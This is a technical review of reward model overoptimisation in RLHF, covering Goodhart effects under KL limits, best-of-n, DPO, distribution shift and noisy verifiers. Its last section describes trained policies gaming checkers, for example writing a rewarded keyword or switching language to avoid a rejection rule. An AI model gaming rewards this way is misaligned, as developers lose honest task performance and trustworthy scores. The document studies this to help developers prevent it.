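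To test the trend, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A small language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers increased the number of pairs, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$ up to 8,192. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy score, to imitate the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

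The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold scores each of four candidate curves explains ($R^2$). Each curve has the form $a + b f(M)$. "Noisy" labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, and this sampling reversed about a third of them.

| Proxy, labels and optimiser | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
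| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but distinguish less clearly between $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests found no difference between them, even with exact labels. For the larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two curves are hard to separate because they have nearly the same shape over this range. If both are scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. They have the same practical meaning for a developer, since on either curve the last doubling of the data, from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons, accounts for only about a tenth of the improvement.

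The good fit doesn't confirm the model behind the theorem. In the model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the compared pairs, but the test used only prompts and responses that the proxy had not seen. The gains must have come from generalisation, which the model represents only loosely, through $p$. The researchers also used the gold score to find the best $n$, which a developer without a gold model can't do. They did not train any policies.

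### When errors defeat a KL limit

Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model can let a policy reach very high proxy scores with almost no gain in quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a KL limit doesn't prevent this, because such a policy can stay arbitrarily close to the starting policy by only rarely producing outputs that the reward model enormously overrates.

Suppose an output's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t \geq 1$. A new policy raises the total probability of outputs with error above $t$ to $1/t$ and otherwise behaves as before.

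| Threshold $t$ | Chance under the starting policy | Chance under the new policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.002 |

The score rises by the same amount in both rows, but the KL divergence falls towards zero as the errors become rarer and larger. True quality barely changes, because the policy behaves almost exactly as it did before. If the errors had a light tail, with a chance of $e^{-t}$ of an error above $t$, the same method would need a KL divergence of about 1 nat to raise the average score by 1 point, however high the threshold.

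The paper's measurements suggest that current reward models avoid this problem. Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and an average score only about 0.02 points higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so worse ones may exist. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 avoids the problem entirely, since a bounded score can't have arbitrarily large errors.

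Even where errors are heavy-tailed, the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training might not find them, and according to the paper, it is more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in the OpenAI experiments needs another explanation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proposes that the errors depend on quality. In its example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average receive an error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive exact scores. The highest scores go mostly to mediocre outputs, because only those can score above their true quality. Selecting the outputs that score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74, while selecting those that score above 3 gives 0.34. Stronger selection therefore lowers quality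 in this example, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. A reward model's average accuracy can't show whether it errs in this way.

### When best-of-n is close to optimal

A different guarantee comes from limiting how much more likely any single output can become. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's error by $\varepsilon$, its root mean square error on the starting policy's outputs. They also define the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$:

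$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient $C^{\pi}$ is the average factor by which $\pi$ has increased the probability of the outputs it produces. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on those outputs is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. Best-of-$n$ can't make any output more than $n$ times as likely, so the average size of its error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

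More samples therefore make it more likely that the set contains a good output, but they also let larger errors determine which output is chosen. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n loses quality at about the rate $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ on some problems, so the harm from larger errors isn't just a weakness of the proof.

Best-of-n with the right $n$ is close to the best possible method when the ideal policy doesn't need to make any output vastly more likely. Consider a mathematics question that the starting policy answers correctly 1% of the time. An ideal policy could give only correct answers by making each of them 100 times as likely. With 500 samples, the chance of having no correct answer is below 1%, so further samples add almost nothing except opportunities for error. When the ideal policy makes a few outputs enormously more likely but has a moderate coverage coefficient, the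 loss from even a well-tuned best-of-n can shrink only as fast as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best method achieves $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would mean a loss of about 0.046 instead of 0.01.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one on the chi-squared divergence, $\tfrac{1}{2}(C^{\pi}-1)$. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big\}$$

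where $\hat r$ is the proxy score and $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's probability now grows in a straight line with its score, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The algorithm samples $n$ outputs, estimates $\lambda$ from them, and then accepts outputs at random with probabilities in proportion to these weights. For a fixed $\beta$, drawing more samples can't push quality below a guaranteed level.

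The chi-squared divergence is also large for the policies that a KL limit misses. In the heavy-tailed example above, it rises from about 50 at a threshold of 100 to about 5,000 at a threshold of 10,000, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* still holds because it concerns KL divergence, but the example shows that the problem lies partly in how developers measure distance.

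In experiments with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, the benefit of InferenceTimePessimism depended on the reward model. On GSM8K with a weak reward model, best-of-n with 8,192 samples lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a better reward model, both methods raised accuracy by about 12%. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers tuned its $\beta$ but left best-of-n at 8,192 samples, where overoptimisation is worst. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because answers were either right or wrong, as in the example of the 1% question, and in theory a well-tuned best-of-n should then do nearly as well.

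### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and rearranges it to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

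The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put this expression directly into the Bradley–Terry loss and use the policy as its own reward model.

Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO have no separate step in which an optimiser can exploit errors in a fixed reward model, but overoptimisation still occurs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As KL divergence increased, the models' win rates rose and then fell. With weak regularisation, the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

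The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point, and its quality declined almost at once. IPO trains towards a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. It kept the KL divergence lower, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline in quality.

The OpenAI curve for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the OpenAI curve for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall, but they don't show which of the two curves is correct. GPT-4's judgements also contain errors, so human preference may peak at a different point.

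Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to underspecification. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. If the starting policy gives these two answers equal probability, any new policy that also does so minimises the loss. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives each of them a probability of 50% and for one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which does not appear in the data. When the researchers trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

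### What a KL penalty changes

The evidence suggests that a KL penalty, which many developers add to prevent overoptimisation, mainly acts like early stopping. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, runs with different penalties reached the same gold score at a given KL divergence, but runs with stronger penalties settled at a lower divergence. Stronger penalties also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

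The wider gap is unsurprising because, for any KL budget, the exact solution of the penalised objective is the policy with the highest proxy score. A penalty therefore helps the optimiser gain more proxy score for the same KL divergence, including score that comes from the proxy's errors.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When they trained policies against judges that gave scores without reasoning first, the training judge's scores kept rising while the gold judge's scores began to fall. They also saw no benefit from a KL penalty, so they trained without one by default.

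A penalty can also stop training too soon. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used an online form of DPO to train policies to write stories, with a judge comparing new pairs of outputs from the current policy. Reducing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak Elo rating from a gold judge, which is based on pairwise wins, from 357 to 1,122. All of these runs stayed within about 1 nat of the starting policy, so they were probably still on the rising part of the curve. The KL estimates are too rough to locate a safe limit.

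*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies rewards from automatic checks instead of learned models. In one setting, a penalty with a weight of 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty kept the policy at the starting model's mixture of correct answers and answers that merely passed the check, when training without it would have reached a better mixture.

Changing the reference policy from which the penalty measures distance may work better than changing the penalty's strength. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Resets gave better results than either a penalty that was weaker from the start or one that weakened on a schedule during training. In theory, the schedule and the resets should lead to the same policy if every stage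 runs to its optimum. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous stage, while a weaker penalty tied to the original policy lets it leave that region in any direction.

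## How a fixed reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes

Distribution shift can lower a reward model's accuracy while its weights stay fixed, because accuracy is an average over the answers it scores, and training the policy changes those answers. Suppose a reward model correctly ranks 90% of pairs of plain-prose answers but only 60% of pairs with bulleted summaries. If 10% of the starting policy's pairs have summaries, the model is 87% accurate. If training raises that share to 80%, its accuracy falls to 66%. Eisenstein and colleagues found that agreement between reward models fell during training, which is one sign of such a shift.

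### Why more of the old data may not help

Training the reward model on more comparisons from the starting policy can fail to keep it accurate as the policy changes, even with unlimited data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why this happens when the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. Training such a model finds the closest fit to those preferences, and which fit is closest depends on which answers are in the data.

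Suppose an answer's quality depends on its level of detail $t$ as $t(8-t)/2$, which rises up to level 4 and then falls. The reward model can only multiply $t$ by a constant. The starting policy writes answers at levels 1, 2 and 3, with qualities of 3.5, 6 and 7.5, so the reward model learns a positive constant from them. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards more detail. At levels 5, 6 and 7, quality falls from 7.5 to 6 to 3.5, but the reward model still scores more detailed answers higher, so it ranks every pair of these answers backwards. A negative constant would rank them correctly, but more data from levels 1 to 3 would only strengthen the evidence for a positive one.

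In general, let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the starting policy's outputs, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on the outputs of the current policy $\pi_i$. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

More data from the starting policy brings the model closer to $\theta^\circ$, not $\theta^*$, and the policy's updates inherit the error.

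This argument doesn't apply to a reward model flexible enough to represent people's preferences exactly, but such a model can still be wrong about answers missing from its training data. Language models give every possible text some probability, so unlimited data from the starting policy would eventually include every answer. Real datasets are finite and will almost certainly lack an answer that the starting policy writes once in a billion samples. The data then doesn't determine the flexible model's score for that answer.

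### Reweighting old comparisons

Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs would address the problem directly, but they are expensive. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels with importance weighting, which counts each comparison according to how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the starting policy $\pi_1$ was:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

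The formula leaves out the label because a person's choice between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. If training has made one answer three times as likely and the other half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Reweighting works only if the old data include some answers of the new kind. The example above has none, so reweighting could not help there. If the starting policy had occasionally written pairs of answers at levels 5 to 7, those pairs would gain weight until they determined the sign of the constant.

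Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so the method works in stages:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the starting policy, label them and train the first reward model.
2. Train the policy against it, for 100,000 samples in the main experiments.
3. Compute the weight of every old pair from the two policies' probabilities, and retrain the reward model on the same labels with these weights.
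4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. Reset the value model and the optimiser's running statistics, which were fitted to the old reward.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Large weights make the result less reliable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the retrained model's loss on the current policy's outputs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N \;+\; W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

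Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $W$ the largest weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily this type of model can fit random labels, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. Both terms are proportional to $W$. If $W$ grows tenfold, you need 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

For whole texts, the weights can become enormous. In the chatbot experiments, answers were 106 tokens long. If the current policy made every token in a pair of such answers just 5% more likely, the pair's weight would be about 31,000. A few such pairs would dominate the training, even if their labels were wrong. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, which limits the weight of any pair to about 1.002. A pair in which every token had become only a third as likely would still have a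 weight of 0.79. The change therefore also removes most of the correction, and the error bound applies only to the unflattened weights.

The staged method still did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in every setting. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers.

| Policy and task | Starting policy | Standard reinforcement learning | Three stages |
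|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three random seeds, and each of the other rows comes from one run. For the smallest model, the extra retraining increased the total time from 549 to 653 minutes.

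Most of the improvement may come from moving the KL reference, as in the reference resets described earlier. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, standard training reached a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. None of the experiments retrained the reward model with equal weights, so they don't show how much the weighting adds. The remaining 4.2 points could also be chance, since win rates varied by a similar amount, from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, when Ackermann and colleagues changed the exponent between 0.001 and 0.03.

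### Accurate rankings that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the training objective is flat when a reward model gives the policy's own outputs nearly equal scores, even if it ranks every answer correctly. Changes to the policy then barely change its average score, so learning can be extremely slow. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores further apart can produce faster progress. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

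A small example shows why. A policy chooses among four answers with equal probability, using a separate adjustable number $z_i$, called a logit, for each answer's probability $p_i$. The effect of changing a logit on the average score $\bar r$ is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Two scorers rank the answers identically, but one uses a narrow range and the other a wide one.

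| | Narrow scorer | Wide scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.011 | 0.373 |
| Gradient for the best answer | 0.004 | 0.125 |
| Probability of the best answer after one step of size 1 | 25.1% | 28.2% |

The narrow scorer's gradient is 33 times smaller. A developer could correct for this by multiplying all the scores by 33, but only if the scorer compressed them equally for every prompt.

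The spread of a reward model's scores depends on the policy. A reward model that sharply separates rude answers from polite ones gives almost no signal to a policy that is always polite. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can work well for one language model and produce a flat objective for another.

Fixed criteria can become less able to distinguish between a policy's answers as the policy trains. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored a writing policy's answers against fixed criteria before training and after 120 steps. With a checklist, the average score rose from 0.878 to 0.945, and the share of prompts on which all the sampled answers tied rose from 19% to 53%. With continuous ratings, that share fell from 50% to 34%, so training doesn't increase ties under every kind of scoring.

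### What normalising each group changes

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the difference between the two scorers in the example. Both give the four answers advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the policy learns equally fast from either.

Normalisation can't restore information that noise has hidden. Suppose each score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. This noise makes up about 0.3% of the variance in the wide scorer's scores but 76% in the narrow scorer's, where the worst answer outscores the best about 14% of the time. Dividing by the scores' standard deviation enlarges the real differences and the noise by the same factor. The narrow scorer would hardly move the policy without this division, but with it the policy takes full-sized steps that mostly follow noise.

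A developer can leave out the division so that groups with small differences have less influence, but training is then slow again wherever the scores are compressed. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, chose this form of GRPO because their reward is a probability and its size is meant to be informative. In one of their runs, on problems the policy usually failed, correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong answers 0.41. An answer key would have given 1 and 0, a gap about three times as large. By the last ten steps, accuracy on the training problems was 19.6%, compared with 23.0% for a policy trained with the answer key. The smaller gap is one plausible reason for the lower accuracy, though the judge also ranked some answers wrongly.

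### Checking accuracy during training

Developers have to check a reward on the outputs of the policy in training to find out whether it stays accurate. Agnihotri and Kapoor used mathematics problems because they could check final answers against an answer key. Their judge, which has about 26 billion parameters, does not see the key and estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions from other models and then froze it.

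The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps, each using eight solutions to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 solutions. All of them were also graded against the answer key, but these grades were not used in training. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the judge was slightly too strict and did not become more lenient as the policy changed. A second judge with the same base model, which read its probabilities from the next token in the usual way, gave an average reward 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy.

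The policy's accuracy on a separate test, MATH500, also rose, from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 76.9%, and one trained on random rewards reached 72.8%.

A steady average gap can hide errors that cancel out, so Agnihotri and Kapoor also measured calibration error by grouping solutions by predicted probability and comparing each group's average prediction with the share that were correct. The judge's typical difference was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the second judge. Good calibration did not guarantee that the judge would choose a correct solution. When only one of the eight solutions was correct, the judge ranked it first 59% of the time.

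Changing the problems had a larger effect than 100 steps of training. The same frozen judge became overconfident on 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved at most three times in eight attempts. It gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The judge had been adjusted on solutions to problems of mixed difficulty, and the adjustment did not carry over to a set where most solutions were wrong.

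Developers can draw only limited conclusions from the stable gap, because the experiment used one random seed, one small policy and one subject, and the researchers' own company built the judge. The judge is also about 15 times as large as the policy, which may make it harder to exploit. In a hundred steps, a policy has little time to find rare outputs that the judge overrates, and such outputs would barely change the average. If the judge overrated one solution in 200 by 0.9, the gap would change by only 0.0045.

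The tasks that most need a learned reward have no answer key, so developers would have to pay people to label samples from the current policy. The results suggest roughly how many labels they would need. The judge's root mean square error on a single solution was about 0.28, so 200 labelled solutions to different problems would measure the gap with a standard error of about 0.02. That is precise enough to detect the overconfidence on hard problems but not a drift from −0.04 to −0.06.

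### Updating the reward with the policy

Two methods from 2026 revise the reward during training without collecting new human labels. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update a reward model using its own scores. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Training then pushes the scores of answers above this prediction further up and the scores of answers below it further down. At first, the method ignores answers within about 1.1 points of the prediction, but it lowers this threshold to zero by halfway through training.

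These examples contain no outside evidence about quality. If the reward model overrates an answer enough to put it above the prediction, the update raises the answer's score further. Wang and colleagues prove that training the policy produces examples on which the reward model's loss is high, under conditions that include an assumption that optimisation exposes the model's errors. Their proof doesn't show that the method labels those examples correctly.

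SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, while further training on existing preference data raised it to 76.4%. When the policy was frozen, SAVE reached only 76.5%, so much of the gain depended on the policy continuing to change. However, the benchmarks use fixed sets of answers, so they don't measure whether the reward model became more accurate on the policy's new outputs.

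Benchmark accuracy depends on the dividing line between positive and negative answers. It fell to 68.6% when Wang and colleagues replaced the learned prediction with the average score of the sampled answers. One likely reason is that some answers always fall below their group's average, even if all of them are good. In one of the paper's examples, two correct answers scored 7.5 and 7.7. SAVE treated both as positive because the learned prediction was 5.4, whereas using their average would have made the 7.5 answer negative.

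In EvoRS, a method by Li and colleagues, a language model scores the policy's answers. Every five steps, a second model, the designer (GPT-5.4), reviews recent answers and their scores. It can propose changes to the criteria, the scoring method, or how the system combines scores. EvoRS then applies the current system and each proposal to the same saved answers. It adopts a proposal only if the change corrects the problem the designer identified and still handles other answers well.

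Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing and roleplay, and three other language models judged the results.

| Reward during training | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed criteria and scoring | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Only the criteria can change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| The whole system can change | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| The final system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

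Changing the whole system helped much more in roleplay than in writing, where the versions differ by less than a point. Part of the advantage over fixed criteria may come from GPT-5.4's knowledge, since the model that did the scoring was much smaller. That can't fully explain the advantage, because the final system also contained the designer's improvements but did far worse in roleplay when it was used unchanged from the start.

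### Comparing scores when the reward changes

Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so retraining a reward model can easily add a point to every score. The training chart then shows an improvement even if the policy hasn't changed. The shift is harmless within a GRPO group scored by one version of the reward model, but it causes errors when a system mixes old and new scores, for example to train a value model or pick the best policy checkpoint.

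Three methods offer some protection against this instability. EvoRS keeps the reward fixed between revisions and compares old and new systems on the same answers. SAVE rescores the current answers with the updated reward model before the policy learns from them. Ackermann et al.'s method resets the value model whenever the reward model is retrained.

These steps keep the training signal consistent, but they don't make average scores from different stages comparable. Developers could score outputs from every stage on one scale with a frozen copy of the original reward model, but that copy becomes less accurate as the policy changes, which is the problem the updates were meant to correct. Developers need human ratings or an answer key to see whether the policy has improved.

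### Training a new policy on the finished reward

A reward model that worked for training one policy may fail to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in simulated control tasks. They trained a policy and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new policy from random starting weights. If the new policy earned a low true reward, they called this a relearning failure.

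In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The researchers always gave the reward model 2,000 comparisons, collected while the first policy trained, but varied the length of that training from 1 million to 8 million time steps. Longer training improved the first policy, but new policies trained with the resulting reward model performed worse. With 8 million steps, most comparisons were between two stretches of good running, so the reward model had little data on the clumsy movement with which a new policy begins. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this caused the worse results, but did not test it separately. In a small grid world, longer training did not have the same effect.

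A reward model trained alongside a policy mainly has to be accurate on the outputs that policy produces at the time. A new policy starts with different behaviour and, as it learns, has to produce outputs that the finished reward model may have been trained on rarely or only early in its training. Importance weighting could cause the same weakness, because it is designed to reduce the influence of outputs that the current policy no longer produces.

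Results for language models are mixed. Wang and colleagues used their improved reward model to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, was 54.2%, compared with 53.3% for the policy trained alongside the reward model and 51.7% for one trained with the original reward model. This test was less demanding than HalfCheetah because the fresh copy was already a capable assistant and started from the same point as the first policy.

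In EvoRS, a new policy trained on the final reward system scored 60.6 in roleplay, slightly below the starting policy and 5.1 points below the policy trained while the system was changing. The final system may have suited only the late policy's answers, as in HalfCheetah, or the new policy may have learned to exploit a fixed reward. Li and colleagues could test these explanations by freezing the final system and continuing to train the late policy on it. If that policy also got worse, exploitation would be the more likely cause.

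## Which reward errors a policy learns to exploit

Reinforcement learning averages out some errors in the reward and amplifies others. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error depends only on whether the output is right, so it affects every wrong output with the same probability. A systematic error depends on the question or on a property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to exploit a systematic error, for example by writing the keyword, but it cannot make a random error more likely by changing what a wrong output contains.

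### How random errors weaken the signal

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and describe random errors with two rates. Suppose an evaluator gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects. It accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ (a false positive) and rejects a correct one with probability $b$ (a false negative). A correct answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the difference matters:

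$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

| Rewards flipped at random | Average for a correct answer | Average for a wrong answer | Learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Flipping 25% of correctness rewards at random halves the training signal but keeps its sign, so the policy still moves towards correct answers. At 50% the signal disappears, and above that, training favours wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with different amounts of noise in the reward. Accuracy rose when the false-positive and false-negative rates added up to less than 1, and fell when they added up to more. In their theory, noise below that threshold slows learning but doesn't change where it ends.

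The factor is exact only if training subtracts the group average without rescaling. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the flips can increase. According to Rad and colleagues' formula, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is $(1-a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the policy answers a question correctly half the time, $\sigma$ is 0.5 with or without the flips, and 25% flips halve the gap from 2 to 1. If it answers correctly 10% of the time, the same flip rate raises $\sigma$ from 0.30 to 0.46, and the gap falls by two thirds, from 3.3 to 1.1.

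A KL penalty can make the loss of accuracy from reward errors permanent. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the starting policy's odds of a correct answer by $e^{(1-a-b)/\beta}$. If the starting policy is right half the time and $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal policy is right 98% of the time under a perfect reward, but only 88% of the time when 25% of rewards are flipped ($a = b = 0.25$).

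Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, tested the same amount of noise by training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and flipping each reward independently with a probability of 25%. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. VIMPO, their alternative to GRPO, uses the reward to fit an implied estimate of future reward instead of scaling each update by the reward. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

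| | Starting model | 25% flips | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.1% | 32.2% | 37.4% |
| VIMPO | 21.1% | 35.9% | 39.5% |

Both methods learned from the noisy rewards, as expected from the positive signal. GRPO achieved about two thirds of the gain it made with correct rewards, and VIMPO about four fifths. We can't use these fractions to test the predicted halving, because the noisy runs lasted 200 steps and the other runs were longer. Each result also comes from a single seed.

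Choosing one output is much more sensitive to random evaluator errors than training is. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), randomly flipping 10% of the evaluator's verdicts removed 43% of the attainable gain from selection, while reinforcement learning lost nothing measurable in two runs. Training averaged the errors over 32 groups of eight answers at each of 80 steps, whereas a single choice has no such averaging. If one of eight answers is correct and a program picks at random from those the evaluator accepts, it keeps the correct answer about 65% of the time with 10% flips, compared with every time with a perfect evaluator.

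Real training runs don't always follow the two-rate model. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for whole questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the two-rate model predicts that this much noise would only slow learning.

Errors can also cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors within groups of eight answers to the same question. Differences in question difficulty may explain part of this correlation. If a verifier can't read the format of a correct answer, it may reject all eight, and the policy then learns nothing from the group.

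### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues built known errors into a program that checks decimal sums, then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B against it. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with the correct checker.

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting symbol | The policy dropped the symbol, then learned normally |
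| Rejects correct answers in English | Learning started late, after the policy found a way around the language check |
| Accepts near misses | Accuracy rose, then stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Accuracy rose, then stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Accuracy fell to nearly zero |

False negatives did less damage than false positives because a policy that avoids them still has to answer correctly to earn a reward. Qwen, for example, learned to avoid them by answering in Chinese. A false positive rewards a wrong answer. A checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every answer by about step 50. The rewards within a group were then usually all equal, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

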